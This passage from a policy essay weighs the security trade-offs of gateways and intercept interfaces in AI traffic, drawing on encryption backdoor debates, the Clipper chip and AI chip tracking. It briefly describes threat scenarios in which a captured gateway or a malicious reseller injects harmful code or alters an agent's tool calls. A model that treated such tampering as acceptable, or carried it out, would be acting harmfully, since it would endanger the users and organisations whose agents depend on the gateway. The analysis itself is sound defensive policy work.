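Law enforcement officials answer that they need the evidence. In a 2015 joint statement, *Deputy Attorney General Sally Quillian Yates and FBI Director James B. Comey*, Yates and Comey complain that products which give users sole control of their data can defeat even a judge's warrant. Christopher Wray, as FBI director, rejected the word "backdoor". Techdirt's *FBI Director Uses January 6 Insurrection To, Once Again, Ask For Encryption* (2021), a hostile article, quotes him as wanting "responsibly managed encryption", which the provider can decrypt under a legal order. Unlike with a backdoor, the company would hold the key and respond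 to a court, so nobody outside would have a way in.

This is a serious answer to the charge that police want weak encryption, but it doesn't address the risk from someone who breaks into the company or works there. In December 2024, FBI section chief Katie Noyes said the bureau wanted encryption managed "much like in telecommunications", according to Tech Policy Press' *The FBI Wants You to Know It Has Not Changed Its Position*. The comparison was awkward because the first reports of Salt Typhoon had appeared two months earlier.

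Most AI model providers already receive their customers' requests in plain text and can hand over stored conversations under a warrant, which is roughly what Wray asked encrypted services to do. A new intercept function would therefore give investigators less additional access than it would in an encrypted messaging app, but it would still give attackers something to take over.

### The Clipper chip and Nvidia's kill switch

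There is a similar dispute over AI hardware. Some US policymakers wanted to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China by requiring built-in controls that would reveal the chips' location or disable them. In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objected that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure.

Nvidia's main precedent was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt people's communications. The keys were held in escrow so that police with legal authority could decrypt those communications. Researchers found flaws, and the government gave up the programme after a public backlash. The best-known flaw, which Blaze found in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. It is therefore stronger evidence that such a system would fail to help police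 than that it would expose users to criminals.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of a bill on chip smuggling, denies that the comparison applies. The group favours location checks that time a signal's round trip to a chip, which locates the chip to within about 50 miles. The checks need only a software update and cannot read the chip's data or disable the chip. The companies, rather than the government, would hold the results and report only credible evidence of smuggling or tampering.

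The reply is persuasive about location checks, because someone who captured the system would learn roughly where some chips were, so H₁ would be small. It is less persuasive about the bill's protections. CAIS Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be construed as requiring them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reads a draft as prohibiting features that weaken security or disable chips without due process. It also notes that the draft postpones more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study, so lawmakers could add them later.

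Nvidia also contrasted hardwired controls with optional software "controlled by the user". On November 30, 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which records each chip's location. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and the US Commerce Department uses its records in audits, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). The tool went from optional to compulsory for these customers in about a year. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reports that Nvidia made the change as its chief executive prepared to answer questions from Congress about how its chips had reached China.

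The feasibility of chip tracking is now less disputed. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a congressman's account that Nvidia staff said they could build it. The Chip Security Act also allows alternatives that avoid a central signal, such as inspections. But *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections, and a smuggler who knows the inspection date can move the chips. A less intrusive alternative satisfies premise 4 only if it is also effective.

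This debate suggests judging a gateway by what someone could do after capturing it, and by whether the people it affects can switch it off. An AI gateway is more dangerous than the Clipper chip on the first count, because whoever captures it could alter communications, while the chip only gave access to them. A gateway that its owner can remove is much less objectionable on the second count.

### A hospital's own gateway

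Suppose a hospital sends all its agents' requests through a gateway on its own server. The agents process insurance claims, so the gateway handles patients' medical details. An intruder in the gateway could read those details or alter the claims. The patients did not choose the gateway and cannot keep their details out of it.

The gateway also benefits the hospital a lot. Besides the usual control over keys and access, it can block requests that contain more medical detail than a task needs. An attested gateway like AEGIS would expose less but could not filter requests this way, and sensors on each machine would miss patterns across the hospital.

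Imagine that monitoring prevents $200,000 of harm a year, and that capture would do $20 million more damage than the intrusions the hospital would face anyway. The gateway is worth having as long as the yearly chance of capture is below

200,000 / 20,000,000 = 1%

Nobody knows the hospital's actual chance of a gateway compromise, but the hospital can affect it. The chance is probably well above 1% for a gateway with a default key that anyone on the internet can reach. It could be well below 1% for one on an internal network with fixed software versions, short-lived credentials and a log that its administrators cannot rewrite. Deleting transcripts after a few weeks also reduces the damage. The hospital's case therefore supports allowing a gateway if it meets strict conditions, rather than banning it. A small clinic with nobody to maintain the server might do better to connect directly to its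 AI provider.

### A chain of resellers

A developer who buys model access through several resellers gets none of these benefits. The resellers don't watch for leaked passwords on the developer's behalf. They offer a lower price, or access to a model that the provider doesn't sell in the developer's country.

Here premise 2 rests on direct evidence of tampering, and the only limits on the operators may be terms of service that nobody enforces. The saving has to be large to justify that risk. If the developer saves $500, and the chance of choosing a gateway that injects malicious code is 9 in 428, the purchase is worthwhile only if such a gateway would do less than about $24,000 of damage on average. A stolen password to an employer's database could easily cost more, and the calculation leaves out the harm from operators who read traffic without altering it.

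A developer who can buy directly from the provider gets the same model with less exposure, so the argument supports avoiding the chain. Someone without that option could run the agent in a sandbox that contains only public code and no passwords. The gateway could still return false answers or harmful code, but it would have little to steal and could not run commands anywhere important. Signed tool calls would help more, if providers offered them.

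### An interface required by law at every provider

The closest of the three cases to the wiretap record would be a law requiring every model provider to build an intercept interface, through which agencies with a court order could copy a chosen user's traffic as it arrived. Each provider would have to keep a list of targets, which foreign intelligence services would want to steal, and users could not avoid the interface by switching providers.

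The law might limit the interface to copying. But the provider's servers also generate the tool calls, so an intruder who entered those servers through the interface might be able to alter the calls. A well-designed interface would be separate enough to prevent this, but the phone carriers' experience gives reason to doubt that every provider would build one. Nextgov notes that American carriers may develop their own wiretap systems, buy them from equipment makers or rely on outside companies. Small AI providers would probably buy theirs from the same few vendors. A single malicious update, like those that reached LiteLLM's users in 2026, could then affect many providers at once.

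A legislature could attach strict security conditions, but it might not keep them. The US telecoms regulator's security ruling after Salt Typhoon lasted ten months. According to TechSpot, the regulator now hopes carriers will voluntarily separate their wiretap systems better from the rest of their networks.

Investigators would gain live access, which could matter in a kidnapping or an attack by an agent that is still running. They can already obtain stored conversations with a warrant, and no live wiretap on an AI company's traffic is publicly known, so the extra benefit is probably small in most cases. The benefit would be larger if many providers adopted sealed systems they cannot read, like Meta's Incognito Chat. To cover those, the law would have to go further than CALEA, which does not require carriers to decrypt messages when they lack the means. The legislature would have to ban sealed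 chats or require a way into them, whereas the Clipper chip was only a voluntary standard. Of the three cases, this is where the argument best supports not building the chokepoint at all.
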